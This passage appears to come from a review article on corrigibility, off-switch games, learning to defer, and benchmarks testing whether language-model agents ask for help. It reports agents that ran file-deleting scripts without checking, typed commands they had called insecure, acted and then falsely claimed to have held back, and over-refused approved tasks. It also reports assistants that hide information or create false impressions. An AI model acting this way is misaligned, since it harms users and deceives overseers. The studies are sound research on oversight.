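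*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more fundamental objection that a robot unsure of a person's utility function still assumes the person has one. If some values can't be compared on a single scale, the function the robot is trying to learn doesn't exist.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate safety rewards that take strict priority over the task reward, an approach that doesn't use uncertainty about the goal. The paper proves that no single reward can satisfy five standard requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of environments.

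### Information that only one side has

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has a program that deletes files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the program is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

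| Operating system | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The assistant does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones. It therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, even though both have the same goal.

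If the assistant could tell the person which program it has, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. In general, an assistant that can share everything it has observed never needs to bypass the person. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the assistant defers less after a partial improvement, either when the person gets more information or when the assistant can send one more message.

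An assistant may even have a reason to keep information from the person. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give three such reasons, all for an assistant that shares the person's goal:

- The assistant knows which versions of a program will work but can't send messages, so it hides the others from the person's list.
- It wants to learn whether the person prefers one type of computer to another, so it makes two computers of the same type look different and watches which one the person picks.
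- It expects the person to make mistakes, so it shows a short summary instead of the full manual.

Suppose the better of two settings is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The manual gives the exact values, while the summary only identifies the better setting. A person who makes fewer mistakes when more seems to be at stake, with β = 1, earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

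Emmons and colleagues prove that the first two reasons disappear if both sides can communicate freely and play well. They add that in practice messages take time and people may misunderstand them. The second reason is the most worrying, because the assistant creates a false impression to learn something it could have asked about.

### Larger assistance games

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes adds 1 point, and each mistake subtracts 1.

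An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong, so doing nothing was the easiest way to avoid losing points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting by using a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, and a tree search to plan with these predictions. The table shows results with a program that imitates human players, on houses that weren't in the training data.

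| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with extra training aids | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player removed one extra block, it removed the rest. The theory predicts this kind of response to correction. But the assistant had no off switch to disable, and the players could undo its mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about shutdown or traps.

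In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which the person can reveal the goal with a single action, so the whole game can be solved exactly. They demonstrate this on a simple block-building task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a person should oversee an agent, but the agent does not learn the person's goal.

### Unknown goals and unknown dangers

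An agent that is uncertain about its goal may be able to predict exactly what an action will do but not whether the person will like the result. It can have a reason to defer even if it could undo every mistake, and it needs a mentor who knows what the person wants. An agent that defers only to avoid traps is uncertain about what its actions will do, and a trusted program that can only identify safe actions may be enough for it.

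An agent can have both reasons to defer. The off-switch formula depends only on the distribution of U, not on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose that in the earlier example, half of the 30 percent risk comes from a trap and half from the person disliking the result. A person who knows only their own wishes can prevent only the second half, so deferring to them is worth 7 − 3 = 4. Deferring to someone who also knows about the trap is worth 7. Kosoy's agent that never sees its own rewards faces both problems, though it needs a very reliable mentor.

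The two reasons for deferring lead to different behavior when nobody is available to ask. The robot in the off-switch game maximizes expected value, so it takes the action worth 1 on average despite a 30 percent chance of losing 20. A pessimistic agent that takes that possible loss seriously would switch itself off.

Pessimism could also help with the problem of fully updated deference. If the mentor has never disabled the off switch, disabling it would be unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem then implies, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to disable it, even after learning the goal. The theorem doesn't cover subtler ways to avoid shutdown, such as persuading the person not to use the switch, unless they also count as simple events that have never happened.

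## Deciding when a handover is worth its cost

The robot in the off-switch game can ask without penalty, so if the human's judgment is perfect, it should ask however small its doubts are. Real mentors need time to answer, get tired and make mistakes. An agent that could ask thousands of questions has to compare the loss each question might prevent with the time and effort it would take from the mentor.

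### From refusing to deferring

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-reading machine should withhold its answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for withholding one, the machine should withhold its answer whenever its best guess has an error probability of c or more. With c = 0.2, it answers only when its best guess has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this decision doesn't require the exact probability. For example, the machine would answer at either 0.88 or 0.96.

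Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that a designer can calculate the machine's error rate from its refusals alone. If lowering the threshold c from 0.10 to 0.09 makes the machine refuse another 2 percent of cases, those cases had an error probability of about 9.5 percent, so the overall error rate falls by about 0.19 percentage points. This calculation depends on accurate probabilities. When they contain errors, Chow's rule also no longer gives the best trade-off, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports better results with a separate threshold for each class.

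Chow's "reject option" puts a fixed price on refusing, but someone still has to decide the case and may get it wrong. Suppose a mistake causes a loss ℓ, the agent errs with probability p, the mentor errs with probability q, and asking costs c. Acting costs pℓ on average and deferring costs qℓ + c, so the agent should defer when

p > q + c/ℓ

If the mentor errs 5 percent of the time and asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should hand over when its own chance of error exceeds 15 percent for a loss of 1, 6 percent for a loss of 10 and 5.1 percent for a loss of 100. As the loss grows, the penalty becomes negligible, but the threshold never falls below the mentor's error rate. Even if a mistake is fatal, an agent that errs 4 percent of the time shouldn't hand over to a mentor who errs 5 percent of the time.

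The agent's uncertainty alone is not enough reason to ask for help. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novel cases, which are unlike the training data, from ambiguous ones, where more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If a scan is ambiguous because it is blurred, a doctor who sees only the same scan may do no better than the agent, but one who can order another test probably will.

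### Learning where the mentor is weak

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin cancer detection program that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at these, the program should decide those cases itself, despite its uncertainty. The error rates below are invented and assume that the two kinds of case are equally common.

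| Kind of case | Program's error | Doctor's error |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without pigment | 20% | 30% |
| Other | 10% | 2% |

The program alone has an error rate of 15 percent. With a confidence threshold, it hands over its lowest-confidence cases first, which raises the combined error rate to 20 percent. Handing over every case gives 16 percent. With the best threshold, the program therefore never defers, and the doctor's skill goes unused. If the program instead keeps the melanomas without pigment and hands over the rest, the error rate falls to 11 percent.

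In learning to defer, Madras and colleagues train the handover rule on the errors of the whole system, including the mentor's. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the mentor's expected loss is the same everywhere. They tested the approach on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The simulated mentor had extra information about each defendant, but the researchers reversed 30 percent of its answers about younger people, making the mentor less accurate overall than the program. The program learned to hand over more of the cases the mentor was good at, and the two together did better than either alone.

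Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simple way to train the predictor and the handover rule as one network. They add an output ⊥, for "defer", to the usual outputs for the possible answers. For each training example, the loss is

−log P(right answer) − [1 if the mentor was right, otherwise 0] · log P(⊥)

Suppose that for some input the three possible answers have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the mentor is right with probability 0.8. The outputs that minimize the expected loss are these four numbers divided by their sum, 1.8, which gives 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for the answers and 0.44 for ⊥, the option to defer. The network therefore defers. In general, it defers exactly when the mentor is at least as likely to be right as the network's best answer. The loss can also include a penalty for asking.

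An alternative is to train the predictor first, estimate the mentor's accuracy separately, and compare the two. This works if both estimates are good, but a predictor with limited capacity or data then uses some of it on cases the mentor will handle anyway. On a set of small photographs with 2,000 training examples, joint training reached 70.1 percent accuracy and separate training 62.3 percent. In a test with a simulated average human who was 95.2 percent accurate, the jointly trained system reached 96.3 percent and handed over about half of the images. The separately trained system reached 95.1 percent, no better than the human alone. On offensive tweets, the two methods did about equally well.

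Joint training has a drawback that these averages don't show. In a synthetic test where it beat separate training by 6.4 points, the best setting gave the predictor no training on examples the mentor had answered correctly. A predictor trained this way works well alongside the mentor but poorly when the mentor is unavailable.

### When a handover changes what comes next

In a sequence of actions, whoever acts now also affects which situations come later. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, therefore compare the whole future cost of each choice. If driver d had control at the last step and the car is in state s, the lowest expected future cost is

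v(s, d) = min over d′ of { control(d′) + switch(d, d′) + E[ driving cost + v(s′, d′) ] }

Here d′ is the next driver, control(d′) is the cost of giving that driver control for one step, and switch(d, d′) is the cost of changing from driver d to d′. The expectation is over the action d′ takes and the next state s′.

The switching cost discourages brief handovers. Suppose that in heavy traffic a human driver saves 0.3 per step, human attention costs 0.1 per step, and each switch costs 1. The net saving is 0.2 per step, and switching to the human and back costs 2, so a handover is worthwhile only if the traffic lasts more than ten steps.

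The researchers tested their algorithm on a simulated three-lane road, with penalties of 2 for driving on grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The machine had learned to drive on a road without other cars, while the simulated human chose lanes using noisy estimates of their penalties. The algorithm started with no information about how either one drove. Over 20,000 episodes of ten steps each, it learned to use the machine in light traffic and switch to the human in heavy traffic. Its regret was sublinear, while using either driver alone gave linear regret. A standard learning algorithm did about as well with one pair of drivers, but worse with ten pairs, because it couldn't apply what it learned about the road with one pair to the others.

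While learning, the algorithm assumes the most favorable driver behavior and road conditions that fit its data. Like R-max, it is therefore optimistic, and it may give control to an untested driver to find out how well that driver does. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. The algorithm also assumes that people drive the same way however often control changes hands, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues concede is often false.

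In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), a manager steps in only when the team gets too close to a failure state. If the team reaches its goal, the manager's reward is 1 − tanh(νρ), where ρ is the number of interventions and ν sets how much each one matters. With ν = 0.1, five interventions lower the reward from 1 to 0.54. The manager therefore learns to pick an agent that will stay away from failure states, so that it doesn't have to intervene again. In small grid worlds, its choices were optimal or nearly optimal. But someone has to specify the failure states, and the manager learns by letting teams reach them.

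### Advice on a budget

In action advising, an agent may ask a teacher for an action a fixed number of times while it learns. This budget implies a penalty for each question, even though no one sets one explicitly. If 50 of the agent's next 1,000 decisions would each gain more than 0.3 from advice, a budget of 50 questions is equivalent to a penalty of 0.3 per question. The agent can't know these gains in advance, so it needs a signal for when advice will help.

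Clouse's gap rule compares the values of different actions. A better signal is disagreement between several estimates of the same action's value. Suppose five networks with different random starting weights estimate the value of crossing the patch as 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9. The average of 0.56 slightly favors crossing over going around, which is valued at 0.5, but the standard deviation of 0.36 shows that the average is unreliable. If all five networks estimated 0.5 for both routes, the gap would be zero, but the agent would still have no reason to ask.

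*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this idea that needs little computation, in which one network has several outputs that learn separate value estimates. The agent asks for advice when the outputs disagree. In a grid world and the video game Pong, it did better than agents that asked at random, asked in states where the choice of action seemed important, or got no advice.

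Nuttall (2022) compared three ways to estimate uncertainty for action advising: ensembles of networks trained on different samples of the data, a single network run repeatedly with random parts switched off, and a network that predicts its own variance. None of these methods is guaranteed to show high uncertainty when the agent is wrong, because networks with similar training can give the same wrong answer. In the CoinRun test with the moved coin, an ensemble was no better than chance at choosing when to ask.

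Later methods let an agent use an answer more than once. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent uses up its advice budget at the start, trains a second network to imitate the teacher, and reuses the imitated advice where that network's uncertainty is low. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent chooses at each step between asking, reusing old advice and acting alone. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the expert attach a general description to an answer so that it can apply to many states.

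Two methods from September 2026 budget the advice an agent gets from language models. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* describes a controller that estimates how useful an answer would be before requesting it. This estimate is similar to the value of information in Bayes-adaptive planning. The web agent in *When and What to Teach* tries each task alone and calls its teacher only after failing. This reduces the number of questions, but it would be useless for a task where the first failure does permanent damage.

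An agent's score while it receives advice can also overstate how well it performs alone. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot that could observe only part of its state scored about 2,500 per episode with guidance from a trained network and about 1,400 without it.

### Prediction sets and robots that ask

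Conformal prediction turns uncertain probabilities into a rule with a guarantee. It needs a set of past decisions for which someone knows the right action. With 99 of them and a permitted error rate of 10 percent, it works as follows:

1. For each past decision, record one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action.
2. Sort these 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
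3. For a new decision, keep every action whose probability is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
4. If exactly one action remains, take it. Otherwise, ask.

The agent discards actions with low probabilities and asks for help if more than one remains. If the model gives three actions probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first remains and the agent acts. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the first two remain and the agent asks. The remaining set contains the right action at least 90 percent of the time, as long as new decisions come from the same distribution as the old ones. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the sets are then larger and the agent asks more often.

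The best-known use of conformal prediction in robotics is KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google published in 2023. A language model proposes several next steps, and KnowNo uses conformal prediction to select which to keep. If a person says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the table, steps for both may remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. In tests on simulated and real robot arms with deliberately ambiguous instructions, KnowNo reached the success rates set in advance and needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods it was compared with. A 2024 successor, introspective planning, gives the language model worked examples of ambiguous tasks before it proposes steps, which further reduces unnecessary questions.

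However, the guarantee holds only on average. If 95 percent of decisions are routine and the set always contains the right action for those, a 90 percent guarantee still holds even if the set omits the right action in all of the dangerous 5 percent. The rule also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be, unless the designer chooses a stricter error rate for risky tasks. It is hard to tell from existing tests how much this matters for robots. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility among the main difficulties of physical action, but only five of the 64 benchmarks it examines explicitly test whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions.

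### Tired mentors

All of these rules depend on the mentor's error rate, which changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly identified fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a mentor who warms up and then tires. In one of their examples, the mentor's accuracy starts at 80 percent, peaks at 95 percent and later falls towards 50 percent. If an error carries a loss of 1 and asking carries a loss of 0.1, the agent should defer when its own error probability exceeds 30 percent at the start, 15 percent at the peak and 60 percent when the mentor is exhausted. An agent with an error probability of 20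 percent should therefore ask at the peak but not at the end.

The mentor warms up and tires only by handling cases, so each handover changes how accurate the mentor will be on the next one. Accuracy rises over the first few handovers, peaks, and then falls. Zhang and colleagues therefore include the mentor's workload in the state and train the handover rule by reinforcement learning. Training raises a penalty on deferring when the agent exceeds a limit on human work, which in effect finds the penalty that matches the limit. On several image datasets, their method was more accurate than earlier ones for the same amount of human work. However, the mentor was simulated and never recovered within a session.

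Mou and colleagues' network learns how a mentor's accuracy changes over a session, instead of assuming a particular fatigue curve. It is also given whether the mentor's recent answers were right. The researchers tested the system with a simulated mentor based on an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply after about 30 of 50 images. The system was right 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for ordinary learning to defer. When they replayed that annotator's real answers, the gain was about the same.

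Most of the gain came from the learned time pattern. Without any feedback on the mentor's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, and delivering feedback only every ten images lowered it even less. Feedback mattered more when the mentor departed from the usual pattern. But the system gets feedback only on cases it hands over, so if it has stopped handing cases to a tired mentor, it can't detect that the mentor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over a case to check.

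### Slow, careless and ignored advice

A delay in the mentor's answer can be worse than a delay in grading that answer, because the agent has to do something while it waits, and waiting has its own risk. A surgical robot can often pause safely, but a car on a motorway can't. If waiting leads to an accident with probability w, the risk threshold for handing over rises by about w. For a loss of 100, a 12 percent risk from waiting raises the threshold from 5.1 to about 17 percent.

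A mentor may also approve whatever the agent proposes. Suppose this happens with probability s, and otherwise the mentor decides carefully. The mentor's error rate is then sp + (1 − s)q, so the agent should defer when

p > q + c / ((1 − s) · ℓ)

If the mentor approves 80 percent of proposals without looking, the agent's threshold for asking rises from 15 to 55 percent for a loss of 1, but only from 5.1 to 5.5 percent for a loss of 100. At a loss of 100 the agent therefore keeps asking, but each question saves much less. With an agent error of 20 percent, a question saves 14.9 if the mentor is careful and 2.9 if the mentor is careless.

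A mentor who approves the agent's proposals too readily is hard to detect if those approvals are the only record of what was right, because the agent and the mentor then both appear nearly perfect. Asking the mentor for an action without showing a proposal, as Kosoy's agent does, helps because the mentor then has nothing to approve.

Bad advice can also do more damage than the agent's own mistakes. In the experiments in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), a teacher who errs recommends the worst available action. If each of the agent's mistakes does 10 units of damage and each of the mentor's does 100, a mentor who errs 5 percent of the time is worth asking only when the agent's error probability is above 51 percent.

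Sometimes the person is in control and the agent gives the advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a person who follows each piece of advice with probability θ and otherwise does something else. In this model, advice can make the right action less likely. If someone would choose the right action 60 percent of the time without advice but follows advice only half the time, advising that action lowers its probability to 50 percent. The paper also gives the agent a fixed penalty for each piece of advice, so that it advises only when it expects the advice to help enough. With a penalty of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for the right action, the agent should advise someone who is right 60 percent of the time only if θ is above 0.7.

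A rule that learns how reliable people are can also reduce their control. When Mou and colleagues' system estimates that an expert is tired, it decides more cases itself, and if that estimate is wrong, fewer people can catch the system's mistakes. Mou and colleagues recommend that experts always be able to override the system, and warn that an employer could use the records of each expert's errors to monitor staff.

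## Whether language-model agents ask when they should

The cost rule for handovers requires the probability that the agent is wrong. The agents in the theorems get it from a posterior or use a substitute, such as distance from familiar states. A language-model agent consists of a language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and software that carries out the commands in that text, such as commands to run code or send an email. It has no explicit posterior unless a designer adds one, as in the agents that explore by posterior sampling. The language model gives every possible next token a probability, but these probabilities measure how likely each continuation of the text is, not how likely each model of the environment is to be correct.

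The mentor is different too. Kosoy's agent only has to hand over control, and the mentor then picks the action. A language-model agent usually has to ask its user a question, so it must detect that something is missing and work out what to ask. The user may also be unavailable.

### Measuring doubt and training it

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, survey ways to turn a model's output into a measure of doubt. Suppose a user wants the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database but doesn't say what counts as quick. A developer can have the model pick a time limit ten times. If it picks 25 seconds six times, 30 seconds three times and 20 seconds once, the entropy of its answers is

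−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The agent could ask whenever the entropy of its answers exceeds some threshold. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "25 s" and "twenty-five seconds". But if the model picks 25 seconds all ten times, the entropy is zero even though the user may have meant 22, because entropy measures only how much the model's answers vary.

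A model can also state its confidence. It is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. A model that is right on 70 percent of questions and always states 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide when to ask. The survey describes a related finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that methods with good overall calibration often do badly at distinguishing right from wrong lines of reasoning about the same question.

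Training can reward calibration directly. Suppose a model that states a confidence c receives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one. If its answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, its average reward is 0.79 when it states 0.7 and 0.70 when it states certainty, so overstating its confidence lowers its average reward. One method in the survey changes the training loss to favor high uncertainty on answers that turn out to be wrong. Another first trains a model to abstain when it is uncertain and then restores its general abilities.

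Rewards of this kind require someone to know the right answers. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) avoids this by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. The model writes tasks that it classifies as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that match the majority, so six out of eight earns 0.75. After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.0 percent on a test of how consistent its judgments were, up from 33.6, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 48.3 percent, up from 39.2.

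A model that called every task feasible would earn the full reward, however wrong it was. Kale and Dhami found that their models drifted towards tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, and added filters to remove such tasks. A test on questions that the models hadn't written, some of them unanswerable, is better evidence. A score that combines precision and recall rose on this test from 56.1 to 63.1 percent for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 percent for Qwen. The skill carried over to these questions, but answering questions is still very different from acting.

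### Tasks with information removed

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether agents ask for what they need. It uses 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could mostly solve. Annotators then added three to five gaps, called blockers, to each task. About 42 percent of the blockers are missing information, such as the cutoff for a quick pit stop. Another 36 percent are ambiguous requests, such as one for countries in the Middle East, and 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

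The agent can ask questions through a tool, and a second language model compares each question with a hidden list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the agent gets the missing answer. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The answers exist only on the hidden list, and the annotators chose details too specific to guess. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models passed it at most 5 percent of the time without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90 percent of the time when given all the answers.

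Agents discover most of the gaps only while working. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but 11 percent when it had the task description and couldn't inspect the database.

The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

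An agent that asks five questions, three of which each resolve one of four blockers, has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.75 and an Ask-F1 of 0.67. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has an Ask-F1 of only 0.145. Unlike the cost rule, Ask-F1 gives every blocker the same weight, whether a wrong guess would mislabel a column or delete a table.

The next table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

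| Model | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Programming, all information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Across both kinds of task, success fell from 75–89 percent to 4–24 percent. Part of this fall comes from the design, because a task fails if even one blocker remains. If Claude Opus 4.6 resolved each database blocker independently with probability 0.61, it would resolve all four in a typical task 14 percent of the time. It would succeed in at least one of three attempts 36 percent of the time, which is close to its actual score. Even an agent that resolved 80 percent of the blockers would miss at least one in most single attempts.

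The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task and mostly built on wrong assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column that, according to the documentation, didn't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, even though it could have asked. It did this in 8 of 20 database failures in which it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up.

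Later entries on the leaderboard score somewhat higher. GPT-5.5 passed 29 percent of all tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27 percent. On programming tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 32 percent, more than three times the best score in the table. Results from the first half of 2026 may therefore not predict newer models' performance well.

### Rewarding well-placed questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received an additional reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. With four blockers, finding one therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 to the reward, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of finding a new blocker. The reward doesn't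 depend on whether the finished program works.

They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, and tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Precision, recall and the share of tasks passed all improved. Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't been trained on, though these gains were smaller.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The evidence doesn't establish this, because both kinds of task used the same question tool and the same kinds of blocker. Every task also contained at least three blockers, so a model could improve by learning that something is always missing. The model that Li and colleagues trained to imitate a Bayesian questioner did poorly on a new kind of task.

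### Agents that press on

Agents that operate a desktop computer can do damage when they guess. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks in *JUST DO IT!?*. A third of the tasks were ambiguous, a third were contradictory or impossible, and a third had harmless instructions that became harmful in context. In one ambiguous task, a user asked the agent to run the script that tidied up a folder. The folder contained two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading it and ran it, deleting all the files.

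On the ambiguous tasks, agents decided to go ahead in 74.0 percent of cases and completed the unwanted action in 42.6 percent. Over all 90 tasks, they decided to go ahead in 80.8 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 95.5 percent. Small models did less damage mainly because they were less capable. For example, Llama 3.2 11B decided to go ahead in 88.8 percent of tasks but succeeded in only 17.7 percent.

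Telling the models to pause and reflect before each step lowered the rate from 63.3 to 21.1 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 percent for GPT-4.1. But reasoning about a danger didn't always prevent it. Given a similar instruction, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the user's private files was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command.

The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably provoked this behavior, so the rates don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. Only pressing on counts against an agent, so one that refused every task would get a perfect score.

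### Eight reasons to stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) close that loophole in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs by a single change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25 percent.

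The pairs cover eight scenarios. In the first five, the agent can detect the problem from the request or the list of available tools. In the last three, it can do so only by using the tools. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three models, out of 17, got right.

| Reason to stop | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | 69.4 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
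| Ambiguous action | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Conflicting constraints | 63.5 | 68.6 | 40.6 |
| High stakes | 53.3 | 48.1 | 43.3 |
| Insufficient tools | 96.7 | 80.0 | 75.4 |
| Tool failure | 49.2 | 66.3 | 76.1 |
| Conflicting evidence | 36.7 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Risk that emerges during the task | 74.2 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
| Average | 59.5 | 59.4 | 52.5 |

The average over all 17 models was 45.7 percent. Models were right 80.6 percent of the time when they should act and 59.1 percent when they should stop. The two best models had similar averages, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5 percent of the tasks where it should act and 65.4 percent of those where it should stop, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 76.5 and 79.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting. Models that completed the task in one half of a pair were no more likely to stop in the other half, and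 if anything were slightly less likely to.

Liu and colleagues found little sign that agents follow the cost rule by becoming more cautious as the possible loss grows. Models refused or asked in 63.0 percent of tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62.0 percent of tasks that only call for information. The comparison is rough because some changes do little harm.

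Agents went ahead without objecting in 19.7 percent of runs where they should have stopped. In another 2.6 percent, they acted and then claimed to have held back. At these combined rates, an agent would get through ten such situations without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer 5 million dollars and failed only because there wasn't enough simulated money.

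A further 17.8 percent of runs count as failures because the agent took no action and didn't explain why. This is a nuisance for the user but seldom dangerous, so the score for stopping understates how often agents avoided harm. A language model wrote the tasks, though three reviewers judged 94 to 98 percent of a sample to be well designed. Each model tested attempted each task only once.

### Too many refusals, and checks outside the model

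Instructions to be careful can make agents too cautious. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested agents on 120 personnel and server tasks where something was missing and 24 where the user had supplied everything and approved the action. In the table, the first number is the percentage of hazardous actions that the agent or its software stopped, and the second is the percentage of approved tasks the agent completed.

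| Model | No safety instruction | Instruction in the prompt | Checks outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |

With the instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 approved tasks. It kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The same instruction made GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro safer and more useful, so a developer can't predict its effect without testing. Shayegani and colleagues had no approved tasks for comparison, so some of the improvement from their prompts may have come from agents refusing too much.

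Before a command runs, the software checks that every required field has a value and tries up to five times to confirm the current state of the system. A separate model then reads the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, and determines whether the user has approved this particular action. These outside checks don't use the agent's uncertainty, but they do depend on prior knowledge, because someone has to specify in advance what each tool requires.

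The three checks have an advantage in the test because they correspond to its three kinds of gap. They would also miss some ordinary mistakes. For example, if a user wants to give Sarah a bonus and the company has two Sarahs, an agent that enters the wrong Sarah's employee number passes the first check.

### Learning when to ask, search or act

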